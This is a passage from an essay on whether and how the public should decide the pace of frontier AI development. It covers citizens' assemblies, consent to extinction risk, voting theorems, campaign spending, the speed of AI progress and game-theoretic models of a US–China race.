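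Members also need interpreters, a reliable internet connection and session times that work on several continents. A member who lacks any of these may contribute less after being chosen by lottery.

### Does an assembly need to mirror public opinion?

Defenders of assemblies reply that an assembly is not a poll. Its purpose is to show what a varied group of people conclude after they have heard evidence and questioned one another, so it should be no surprise if they end up disagreeing with the public. This is a good answer to one objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who argues that members stop representing the public's preferences once they change their minds. (In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017), she also opposes giving such groups the power to decide.)

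Spada and Peixoto distinguish between how well an assembly's members reflect the population at the start and how closely their conclusions match what the whole population would decide after a similar process. Organisers who claim the second still need a group that starts out like the population. If an assembly has too few people who distrust experts, its members may never hear the questions those people would have asked.

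People relying on an assembly's conclusion also need to know that another group would reach a similar one. Members influence one another, so the views of 40 people in one assembly are not independent evidence. In surveys that sample people in groups, statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. If r were only 0.1, the 40 members would provide about as much information as eight people questioned separately.

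Adding members to the same assembly would not solve this, because they would all hear the same speakers and the same persuasive colleague. Several independent assemblies would help more. Spada and Peixoto knew of no case in which organisers had combined parallel assemblies drawn from one large representative sample. They add that this would be hard if each assembly wrote its own proposals, because the assemblies would then vote on different things.

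The reply is most convincing when organisers claim less for the assembly. If an assembly gives its reasons, other people can judge them without knowing whether the members were typical, as they could judge the Cambridge board's laboratory rules. A lottery also keeps out organised groups better than an open invitation, the method that weakened the public meetings in Britain's GM debate.

Several practical guides recommend that assemblies adopt only proposals with about 80% support. This gives some protection against sampling error, since support among the public could be nearly 30 points lower and still be a majority. But it also favours the status quo. If 31 of 40 members wanted frontier AI development to slow down, the other nine could stop the assembly from recommending it.

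## Does the public have a right to decide?

People have a strong claim that companies may not expose them to a risk of extinction without public approval. This doesn't settle who should give the approval. A legislature could give it, and a national referendum would leave out most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

### Consent to a risk of death

Sidley bases his call for a vote on what he calls, in Daily Maverick, the "consent problem". He quotes Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, who claims that the heads of top AI labs see a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity and will accept that risk. "Did they ask us?" Harris says. Harris names nobody, so the 20% is hearsay. But thezvi recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement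 in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument from consent runs as follows:

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. Companies that build frontier AI are exposing everyone to such a risk.
3. Almost nobody has consented.
4. The companies must therefore stop until they have consent.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates the first premise with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it starts to open. The driver asks the passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. The passengers would refuse, though the driver did at least ask them. Häggström admits that AI offers far more than five minutes and that nobody knows the probability of disaster. He still thinks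 a developer has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because eight billion lives are at stake.

The second premise shouldn't depend on what developers admit, or a company could escape the duty by denying the danger. It has to rest on evidence, and many opponents reject the argument at this step. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, said in a debate that the chance of doom was 0.01%, though he later said he had made the figure up on the spot.

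Others object to the first premise because societies accept cars, aircraft and chemical plants through elected governments, without a vote on each or the consent of every person. Häggström largely concedes this. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who pointed out that medicine's rule of informed consent doesn't work for large projects. Giving everyone a veto would block any project that affects many people, but without a veto some people bear a risk they refused. Häggström settles for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is the central issue and voters understand it.

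The scale and irreversibility of the possible harm affect whether the public has a right to decide. After a plane crash, regulators can ground the model, courts can compensate families and voters can remove the minister. Extinction would leave nobody to do any of this, so the usual arrangement, in which officials act and voters judge them later, would not work, and voters have to give their approval first. People also cannot avoid the risk by moving away or refusing to buy the product.

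Neither point shows that approval requires a referendum. If a parliament voted openly to accept a stated level of risk, after an election fought on the question, that would come close to what Häggström asks for. No legislature is known to have held such a vote.

Governments have risked everyone's lives before. Ahead of the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead without the public knowing. A reader of Häggström's blog is right that most decisions in history involved no vote or consent, but this doesn't show that the people with power were entitled to act that way. Wartime secrecy may excuse the physicists, but AI companies don't have that excuse.

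Consent would also have to cover the total risk, since voters who approved the risk from one model would not have approved the combined risk from many. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2% in return for AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%.

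### Patients who can't wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, but he now stresses the harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

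His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded and ended ageing. Building it now would raise their average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the risk would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

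Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research that reduces the risk over time. Waiting is then often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best delay further. He considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work.

Average life expectancy hides a conflict between people with few years left and people with many. Suppose successful AI development would leave everyone with 60 years to live. Someone who now has five years left would gain, on average, at any risk of death below 92%, while someone with 55 years left would gain only if the risk were below 8%. Both positions can be reasonable, and a calculation of average life expectancy can't show that the first person has the right to gamble with the second's life. In surgery, by contrast, the patient consents and only the patient's life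 is at risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström wants "a solid majority of the world's population" to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that people would accept odds like Bostrom's. A reader who objected to Häggström would accept a 1% risk of extinction for a 99% chance of a thousand good years for everyone, and warns him not to take the result of a referendum for granted.

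Patients can answer that nobody has asked them about a delay either. The usual reply is that endangering people is different from failing to rescue them. A dying woman may take an experimental drug, but she may not test it on her neighbours, even if it is her only hope. This is a good reason to let the neighbours refuse, but not to withhold a drug that endangers only her. Patients therefore have a much stronger complaint against a law that also stops specialised medical AI.

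### A say for everyone affected

A second argument starts from an idea about democracy. In the words of Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." The argument needs only one more premise:

1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI may significantly affect everyone.
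3. Everyone should therefore have a say in them.

In the 2007 article *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin examines the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He argues that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it, so the electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. An electorate that wide seems absurd for most subjects, but it is appropriate for a technology that might kill everyone.

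The obvious objection is that no world electorate exists. Fung and Gray write that a decision may profoundly affect outsiders, but a democracy organised by territory gives them no democratic way to influence it. Some philosophers prefer a narrower rule, that the people who must obey a law should make it. Cristina Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, argues that democracy can extend beyond the nation state without giving up this rule. The rule lets American voters regulate American companies without asking foreigners, but it doesn't permit them to put foreigners in danger.

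A national vote has more authority to restrain AI than to approve it. Americans who vote to accept the risk can accept it for themselves, but eligible US voters are only about 3% of the world's population, and they can't accept it for people in other countries. If they vote to restrain their own companies, people abroad may lose some benefits but face no new danger from those companies.

That asymmetry disappears if restraint lets a less careful developer take the lead, because a vote to slow down could then endanger foreigners too. In that case, only an agreement between countries would deal with both dangers.

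Poorer countries have an interest in faster progress as well as in safety. A country with few doctors has more to gain from cheap AI medical advice than one with many. In Meta's 2023 forum, Brazilian participants ended up far more likely than Americans to think that AI had a positive impact, so an American majority for slowing down may not reflect opinion in Brazil. Inequality between countries can also be a reason for restraint. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* argues that unless superintelligence comes from a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

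Children cannot vote anywhere that could decide the pace of AI development, although about three in ten people alive are under 18 and they have the most years to lose. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss whether people with more at stake in a decision should get more voting power. For example, parents could cast extra votes for their children. For AI, choosing the weights would reopen the dispute over pace, because weighting votes by the years people could lose would favour the young, while weighting them by the need for a quick cure would favour the old and the sick.

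Whether future people should have a say is an even harder question. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all affected principle doesn't require us to include them. One common reason for this view is that large decisions change who meets whom and therefore who is born. A person born in 2200 could not complain that a different policy would have given her a better life, because under that policy she would not exist. Many people find this hard to accept when the decision might mean that nobody is born at all. Either way, voters can't consult future people, but they can prefer choices that a later generation could reverse, such as a pause, provided that someone can end it.

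### What would "strong public buy-in" mean?

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and there is "strong public buy-in". This would give the public a veto, because the ban would stay in place without public support even if scientists were satisfied.

The organisers did not define buy-in, and they used two definitions of superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The introduction to the Statement, which thezvi reproduces, has "essentially all" instead of "most". A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so the ban could apply much earlier under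 the first.

The institute's claims show why it matters how public buy-in is measured. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that AI developers had not asked humanity whether what they were doing was all right, and that "We did", but the institute had polled only American adults. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development, so the 95% may include people who had no opinion.

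Others have proposed thresholds. Häggström's threshold, a solid majority of the world's population, is at least imaginable, though nobody could hold the vote today. The project page *Extinction Bounties* would require far more than 99% of humankind to agree before anyone takes irreversible steps towards replacing people with AI. At that level, 1% of people could block the technology permanently. Bloomington's draft requirement of 95% of registered voters had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

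A poll would be the easiest test to influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls colleagues saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. Companies would spend heavily to get a favourable poll if it could lift a ban that was costing the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. Advertising could influence a formal vote too, but opponents would at least know when to make their case. Since opinions about AI can change within days, a second vote some months later would be better evidence of lasting support.

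The Statement also puts the burden of proof on developers. Tegmark defended this in a debate with Ball (The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). He argued that American law should treat AI like medicine, which drug companies cannot sell until they show independent experts that its benefits outweigh its harms. In his view, lawmakers would not need to define superintelligence, because they could list unacceptable harms, such as loss of control, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them.

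Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but the US regulator refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 children it is thought to have harmed were born elsewhere. The correct history supports his argument better, because the burden of proof kept the drug off the American market.

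Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators set standards for turbine blades and other parts rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Those standards are based on long experience, which doesn't exist for superintelligence. He also argued that scientists would have to build much of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that under a ban only a specially approved group could do that, which would give it a dangerous monopoly.

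The first objection, that nobody could ever strictly prove a superintelligence safe, is easy to meet because a regulator can ask for low risk instead of proof. thezvi, who signed the Statement, agrees that strict proof is impossible. The second objection is more serious, because developers can never meet the requirement if the safety evidence can come only from research that the law forbids. Ball told his critics that the phrase "until proven safe" worried him, and that he would have kept quiet about a statement that said "never". A workable law would therefore have to say which experiments may continue and who may inspect them.

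DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, concludes that the two conditions, scientific consensus and public approval, amount to a permanent ban because neither can be cleanly met. This overstates the difficulty of winning public approval. Voters have approved contested technologies before, as the Swiss did when they rejected a ban on GM animals in 1998. Scientific consensus looks harder to reach.

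Tegmark's analogy with drug regulation doesn't support the second condition, public buy-in. Drug regulators rely on experts and don't ask whether the public likes a medicine, because patients can decline to take it. The case for buy-in has to rest on the argument about consent, which applies when people can't decline.

### Freedom of research and enterprise

Some opponents argue that no majority has the authority to stop AI development. In their view, scientists have a fundamental right to do research and entrepreneurs have a fundamental right to run a business, and majorities may not override such rights.

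Some democratic theorists think there should be limits on what a majority vote can decide. Lafont holds that majority rule alone can't legitimately settle questions about fundamental rights, and that people must be able to challenge such decisions on their substance, for example in court. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would ideally extend the vote to an unlimited range of people, but he thinks there should always be limits on what they may vote on.

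The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business and says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". But it allows proportionate limits on these freedoms to protect the rights of others. A virologist needs permission to work with dangerous viruses, and few people think this violates her academic freedom.

These rights affect what kind of restriction the public may impose. A pause that ends when developers meet a safety condition is easier to justify than a permanent ban. A limit on the largest training runs is also easier to justify, because it would leave most university research alone. A court would also want evidence of danger and would not accept a majority's fear in its place. The freedom to do business is the weaker of the two rights, since governments regularly restrict or close whole industries.

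The same principle counts against a vote in favour of AI. If a majority can't take away a researcher's freedom just by outvoting her, it can't take away a neighbour's right not to be killed by outvoting him. Even after a referendum victory, an AI company would still have to show that the risk was low enough to impose on the people who voted no.

### May people chosen by lottery decide for everyone else?

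A citizens' assembly could hear evidence that most voters never will, which raises the question of whether its decision could bind them. Hélène Landemore's case, made at length in her book *Open Democracy* (2020), comes down to this:

1. Political equality means that everyone should have an equal chance of holding power.
2. Elections favour people with money, connections and confidence.
3. A lottery gives everyone the same chance, and a diverse group that deliberates can make good decisions.
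4. An assembly chosen by lottery may therefore make laws, provided that the public has authorised it and can still take part.

In practice, quotas and refusals make the chances only roughly equal. Landemore has applied the idea to AI for several years. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that the United Nations commission a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would then write specific policies. They noted that Altman had described a global deliberation involving all humans as his "dream scenario".

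Lafont objected in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to it blindly. In a later article, she defines deference as politically blind when a person has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way, even if they know a lot about politics.

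Suppose a 99-member assembly votes 60 to 39 to ban superintelligence. A nurse who was not selected for the assembly has to obey the ban, though she has no more reason to think that the 60 share her values than that the 39 do. In Lafont's view, even if she had voted to create the assembly and could vote to abolish it, she would not be governing herself, just as people who appoint a dictator they can later dismiss do not govern themselves while the dictator rules.

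*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique* (2024), from a blog that supports government by lottery, answers that the public would know what was being decided. It suggests pairing the assembly with an elected chamber, so that any bill would face public scrutiny before it became law. Scrutiny alone doesn't meet Lafont's point, because the nurse could follow every debate and still have no influence over the result. The elected chamber does more to meet it, since she may have helped to choose its members for their values, but the assembly could then no longer make binding decisions on its own.

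A better answer starts from Lafont's concession that a citizen isn't deferring blindly if she accepts majority rule because it gives her the best chance of getting her way. If an assembly closely mirrored the population, a citizen with no view on AI would have a similar reason to accept its decisions. If informed opinion splits 60 to 40, there is a 60% chance that she would agree with the majority once informed. This argument works less well for someone who knows that her values are unusual, and for small assemblies, which can easily misjudge where the majority lies.

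Lafont's objection also applies to referendums. She considers it equally blind to accept a decision simply because a majority of all citizens made it. She values the chance to change other people's minds before the decision and to challenge the result afterwards. A referendum lets the nurse try to change minds during the campaign and then vote, while a closed assembly lets her do neither.

Lafont does support assemblies that help the public to decide. They could explain the arguments before a referendum, or examine proposals from citizens and pass the best ones to parliament. She doesn't want voters to follow an assembly's advice without reading its reasons, because this could turn 65% support for a measure into a misleading 80%. But if assemblies are purely advisory, politicians can pick the recommendations they like. Vrydagh (2020) reports in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that this is one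 reason for the growing calls to give assemblies more power.

Landemore also sees a place for referendums, so she and Lafont could probably both accept a process in which an assembly drafts a law on frontier AI and the electorate votes on it. They would still disagree about a global assembly with binding powers. Under Lafont's argument, such an assembly could only advise, because there is no world electorate to confirm its decisions.

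## Would public decisions on AI be competent, timely and effective?

Ordinary people can probably judge an AI policy well if they take the time to study it, but a referendum gives each voter little reason to do so. Public votes are slow compared with AI progress, though voters can set rules before anyone needs them. The hardest problem is that a country that slows down alone may just let its rivals take the lead.

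### Condorcet's arithmetic

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known mathematical argument for majority voting, now called Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

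| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The 84% is the sum of the probabilities of every result with at least 51 correct votes. The probability of exactly k correct votes is C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 101. The last column is the mirror image, so a large electorate whose members are each right slightly less than half the time will almost certainly get the answer wrong.

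Voters' independence is the first thing to fail in a campaign. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they have still seen the same advertisements and news reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that such shared influences tend to make people right or wrong together.

Suppose public information about AI leads voters towards the right answer in seven campaigns out of ten, and each voter is then 55% likely to be right. In the other three it misleads them, and each voter is only 45% likely to be right. A majority of 101 voters would be right about 64% of the time (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 16%). A majority of 100 million would be right 70% of the time, and adding more voters would not raise that figure.

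The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a new model could escape its developer's control is a factual question, although the evidence may be too thin for any group to answer it reliably. How much danger to accept in return for earlier cures is mostly a question of values. A ballot measure on the pace of AI would combine both questions, so getting the facts right wouldn't show that the majority had chosen well.

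### Landemore's case for diversity

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) gives a different argument for trusting large groups. It relies on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem, look for solutions and predict results. Her example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a single doubtful juror gets the others to re-examine the evidence. Together they reach a verdict that none of them could have justified alone.

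The mathematics behind this is a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best ones. A simplified version of an example from *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how it works. Four AI policies, A to D, score 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can improve A into B and C into D, and Bo can improve only B into C.

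Ann is the better problem solver. Averaged over the four possible starting points, her final score is 75 and Bo's is about 69. But starting from A, two people who think exactly like Ann will stop at B, while Ann and Bo together will continue to C and then D.

Romaniega objects that the theorem's assumptions contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that everyone scores the policies identically, that nobody makes a policy worse, and that for every policy except the best, someone can improve it. A large enough random group must then unanimously reach the best policy. The supposedly elite group loses because it consists of copies of one person. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, which exclude these copies, ability matters much more than diversity, though he still thinks diversity is valuable.

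The assumption that everyone scores the options identically is especially doubtful for AI, because patients who can't wait for new treatments would score a ten-year pause differently from people who mainly fear extinction.

The theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* proves that the theorem's assumptions can't all hold when there are only two options. One assumption is that every solver fails from some starting point. With two options, a solver can fail only by starting at the wrong answer and staying there, so every solver must get stuck on it. But the theorem also assumes that at least one solver can move on from that answer.

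This makes the theorem irrelevant to most referendums, but it could still apply to an assembly that drafts proposals, as the Swiss one did. For the final vote, Landemore argues instead that errors tend to cancel out when people judge by different criteria. If one voter judges a presidential candidate on social policy and another on the economy, the second may be right where the first is wrong.

Landemore accepts that a majority vote amplifies an error most people share, but thinks this is unlikely to be severe in a free society that encourages dissent. Page seems to have been more cautious than Landemore about what his theorem could do for democracy, and a 2016 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians suggests that she has overextended it.

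### Caplan and Brennan on voters

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters commonly make the same mistakes. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he compared the answers of economists and ordinary Americans in a 1996 survey. The public was more hostile to markets and foreign trade, more worried about losing jobs to new technology, and more pessimistic about the economy. Caplan argues that because a single vote almost never decides an election, voters can hold comforting or angry beliefs without suffering any consequences themselves.

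If he is right, fear for jobs would make people want to slow AI down, while suspicion of foreigners would make them want to stay ahead of China. It is hard to predict which bias would have more influence.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to be ruled by incompetent voters, similar to a defendant's right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. He is therefore open to epistocracy, in which people with more political knowledge have more power. The case for epistocracy seems strong when a decision could affect everyone's survival.

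Condorcet's arithmetic can also favour experts. Eleven experts who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the 101 voters. But a majority of 1,001 such voters would be right more often than the experts, provided their errors were independent.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them with enough certainty to justify letting them rule over the rest. His objection is especially strong for AI, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for companies that profit from them, and these experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Brennan's principle would also apply to the executives who now set the pace of AI development, since the public has no way to check their competence either.

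Caplan's point about incentives applies less to assemblies, because one vote among 40 might well decide the outcome and members have paid time to learn. Austria's wealth assembly improved its members' knowledge, and the Cambridge review board of 1976 produced safeguards close to those leading scientists had already proposed, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). In a referendum, most people would vote without this preparation.

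### Money, wording and the status quo

A campaign can greatly change support for a ballot measure. In September 2012, about 60% of California voters supported Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Monsanto and other opponents spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the measure lost 51% to 49%.

Companies can also win a vote for something they want. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. Opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with almost 59% of the vote.

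Neither case proves that money decided the result, because companies spend most when they expect a close contest. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber concluded in 1999 that spending was more effective at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. In 2006, the economist Thomas Stratmann found that television advertising in California helped both sides. AI companies could therefore hope to defeat a proposed limit, or to win public approval for continuing development.

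The technology industry's spending might achieve less than it hoped. Campaigners said the industry heavily outspent them on the 2026 data-centre measures, and voters still chose limits almost everywhere. But those voters could picture the building and the electricity bill. The danger from a training run is harder to see, so advertising has more room to shape what people think of it.

Voters who are unsure often prefer to leave things as they are. Only about 40% of statewide citizens' initiatives in the United States have passed since 1904, although some failed because they were badly drafted or unpopular from the start. Support for change also falls during many referendum campaigns. The pattern has exceptions, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016.

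The status quo could favour either side in a vote on AI. A data-centre ban leaves a town as it is, which may have helped the 2026 measures. A limit on training would interrupt something companies already do, so doubtful voters might reject it. If voters were deciding whether to end an existing pause, the same caution would help to keep it in place.

The wording of the question also matters. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from that year. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and each pollster worded the question differently. Different dates and samples may explain some of the gap, but 22 points is enough to change the result of most referendums.

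Officials can test a question's wording before a vote. Before the 2016 referendum, the UK's Electoral Commission rejected a draft that asked whether the country should "remain" in the European Union, because it named only one of the two options. Campaigns may also reduce the effect of wording. In a 2015 survey experiment on ballot measures, the political scientists Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that wording mattered much less once people had seen endorsements and arguments from both sides.

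### Too slow for AI?

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic said this length was doubling roughly every four months. A month earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

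At four months per doubling, the length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over m months. Earlier public decisions took long enough for this to matter:

| Decision | Time taken | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Austria's nuclear referendum, from law to vote, 1978 | Just over 4 months | 2 times |
| The Cambridge moratorium, 1976–77 | 7 months | 3.4 times |
| France's citizens' convention on climate, 2019–20 | 9 months | 4.8 times |
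| Switzerland's nuclear moratorium, from Chernobyl to the vote, 1986–90 | 53 months | Nearly 10,000 times |

A model that could complete 16-hour tasks when a nine-month assembly began would be able to do almost two weeks' work by the end. (The Swiss figure isn't a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. METR also considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours.)

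*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, claims that panels can reconvene fast enough to match technological change. But the French convention, one of its examples, needed seven long weekends.

A better reply is that the public doesn't have to keep up with each model. If people have decided that a 1% risk of extinction is unacceptable, they don't need to meet again when a new model is better at programming. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) would leave the technical diagnosis of an incident to specialists. An assembly would decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and would judge afterwards whether the officials stayed within those limits.

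No citizens' assembly could have met in time to handle OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, but one could have decided a year earlier who must approve a restart and what evidence they need to see.

Rules made in advance may miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and they can become outdated, as happens with compute thresholds. They also give considerable power to whoever decides that a limit has been reached.

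A standing body could revise public decisions on AI as the technology changes. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three model constitutions, documents like the one Anthropic uses to guide Claude. Companies would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. Members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and a government AI centre could call them back if the technology outgrew their choices. The length of tasks AI can complete could grow 64-fold during a single term, so without the power to call members back, their choices could become outdated before the term ended.

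In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore also changes her plan because time may be short. She would still prefer several years of assemblies and local referendums around the world, but she now argues for starting with the AI-run consultation she wants from the companies, because it could produce draft principles within months. If AI advanced faster than expected, the world would at least have that draft, though no court could enforce it.

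### Slowing down alone

Even a wise and timely vote might achieve little if it covers only one country. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes and disputes this objection. According to the objection, the United States has no choice but to race, because if it slowed down, it couldn't be sure that China was doing the same. President Trump put the point more bluntly in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" in remarks that Hendrix quotes.

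This way of thinking is several years old. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to a belief held during the Biden administration that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. That belief helped justify restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

How much a country could achieve by pausing alone depends on its lead. Suppose American companies were eight months ahead and stopped. The frontier would not advance for about eight months, or longer if their rivals had relied on copying them. That time might be useful for safety research, but afterwards the Americans would no longer control the pace.

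Investment can also move. The Cato Institute notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia around the time of the November votes, but doesn't show that the votes caused the decision.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma?

Landemore and Tang reply that countries are in a stag hunt, a game theory scenario from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will.

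In the stag hunt comparison, the stag is frontier AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The comparison applies both to competition among the labs and to competition between the United States and China. American companies use the rivalry with China as an excuse to keep racing each other, warning that China will win if anyone regulates them.

Suppose the results for one country are worth the following:

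| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country paces | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 3 |

If the rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so pacing is better only if p is above 0.75. A government that puts the chance at 60% would race, even though it would prefer a joint slowdown. Inspections that raised its estimate to 90% would lead it to pace without any threat or payment.

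Now suppose that racing against a rival that paces is worth 5, because the winner can dominate the loser. Racing is then worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, which is more than 4p at any probability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Proof that the rival is pacing no longer helps, and it makes racing more attractive, because racing is worth 5 against a rival that paces and only 3 against one that races.

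Between these cases, racing against a pacing rival is worth some value t between 3 and 4, and pacing is the better choice only if the probability that the rival paces is above 3/(7 − t). At t = 3.5 that threshold is about 86%. At t = 4, pacing only equals racing, even if the rival is certain to pace.

A prisoner's dilemma can still have a solution if cheating is punished. Cheating on joint pacing gains a side 1 (5 instead of 4), so a penalty worth more than 1 would make it less attractive than keeping the agreement. Retaliation could do the same if the two sides face the choice repeatedly. A cheater would gain 1 in the first round and then lose 1 in every later round, as both sides raced for 3. Cheating brings no net gain if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also notes that repetition can make a prisoner's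 dilemma more like a stag hunt. But retaliation works only if there is a next round, and a country that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance may not expect one.

Which game describes the AI race depends largely on how dangerous people think superintelligence is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build it is a stag hunt (which it calls a "trust dilemma") because the winner could lose control of what it built. In its example, the United States believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Leaving aside any benefit from winning, America should then race only if the risk of losing control in its own attempt is below 20%.

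Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Trump is in this position, since his remark describes winning as simply good. Landemore and Tang's argument works for leaders who already fear the technology but would do little to persuade the others. A public assembly might still help if it convinced a government that the danger was real, because that would change the payoffs as well as the level of trust.

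A vote could also reduce the risk of slowing alone by making the limit conditional. American voters could approve a cap on training that took effect only after inspectors confirmed the same cap in China. In the first table, this would earn America 4 if China joined and 3 if it didn't, so America would lose nothing by approving it. If cheating would earn a country 5, inspectors would have to keep checking after the cap began, and someone would have to be able to punish violations.

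### Could China take part?

China could join an agreement without holding a referendum, but its government would have to limit its own developers and let others check that it had done so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but leave today's safe applications available. They make verification central because the two countries don't trust each other.

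In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that scientists should build verification tools before anyone demands political trust. Cryptography can already prove to an outsider that a step took place without revealing a model's contents or training data. Dong admits that the tools and standards are far from settled.

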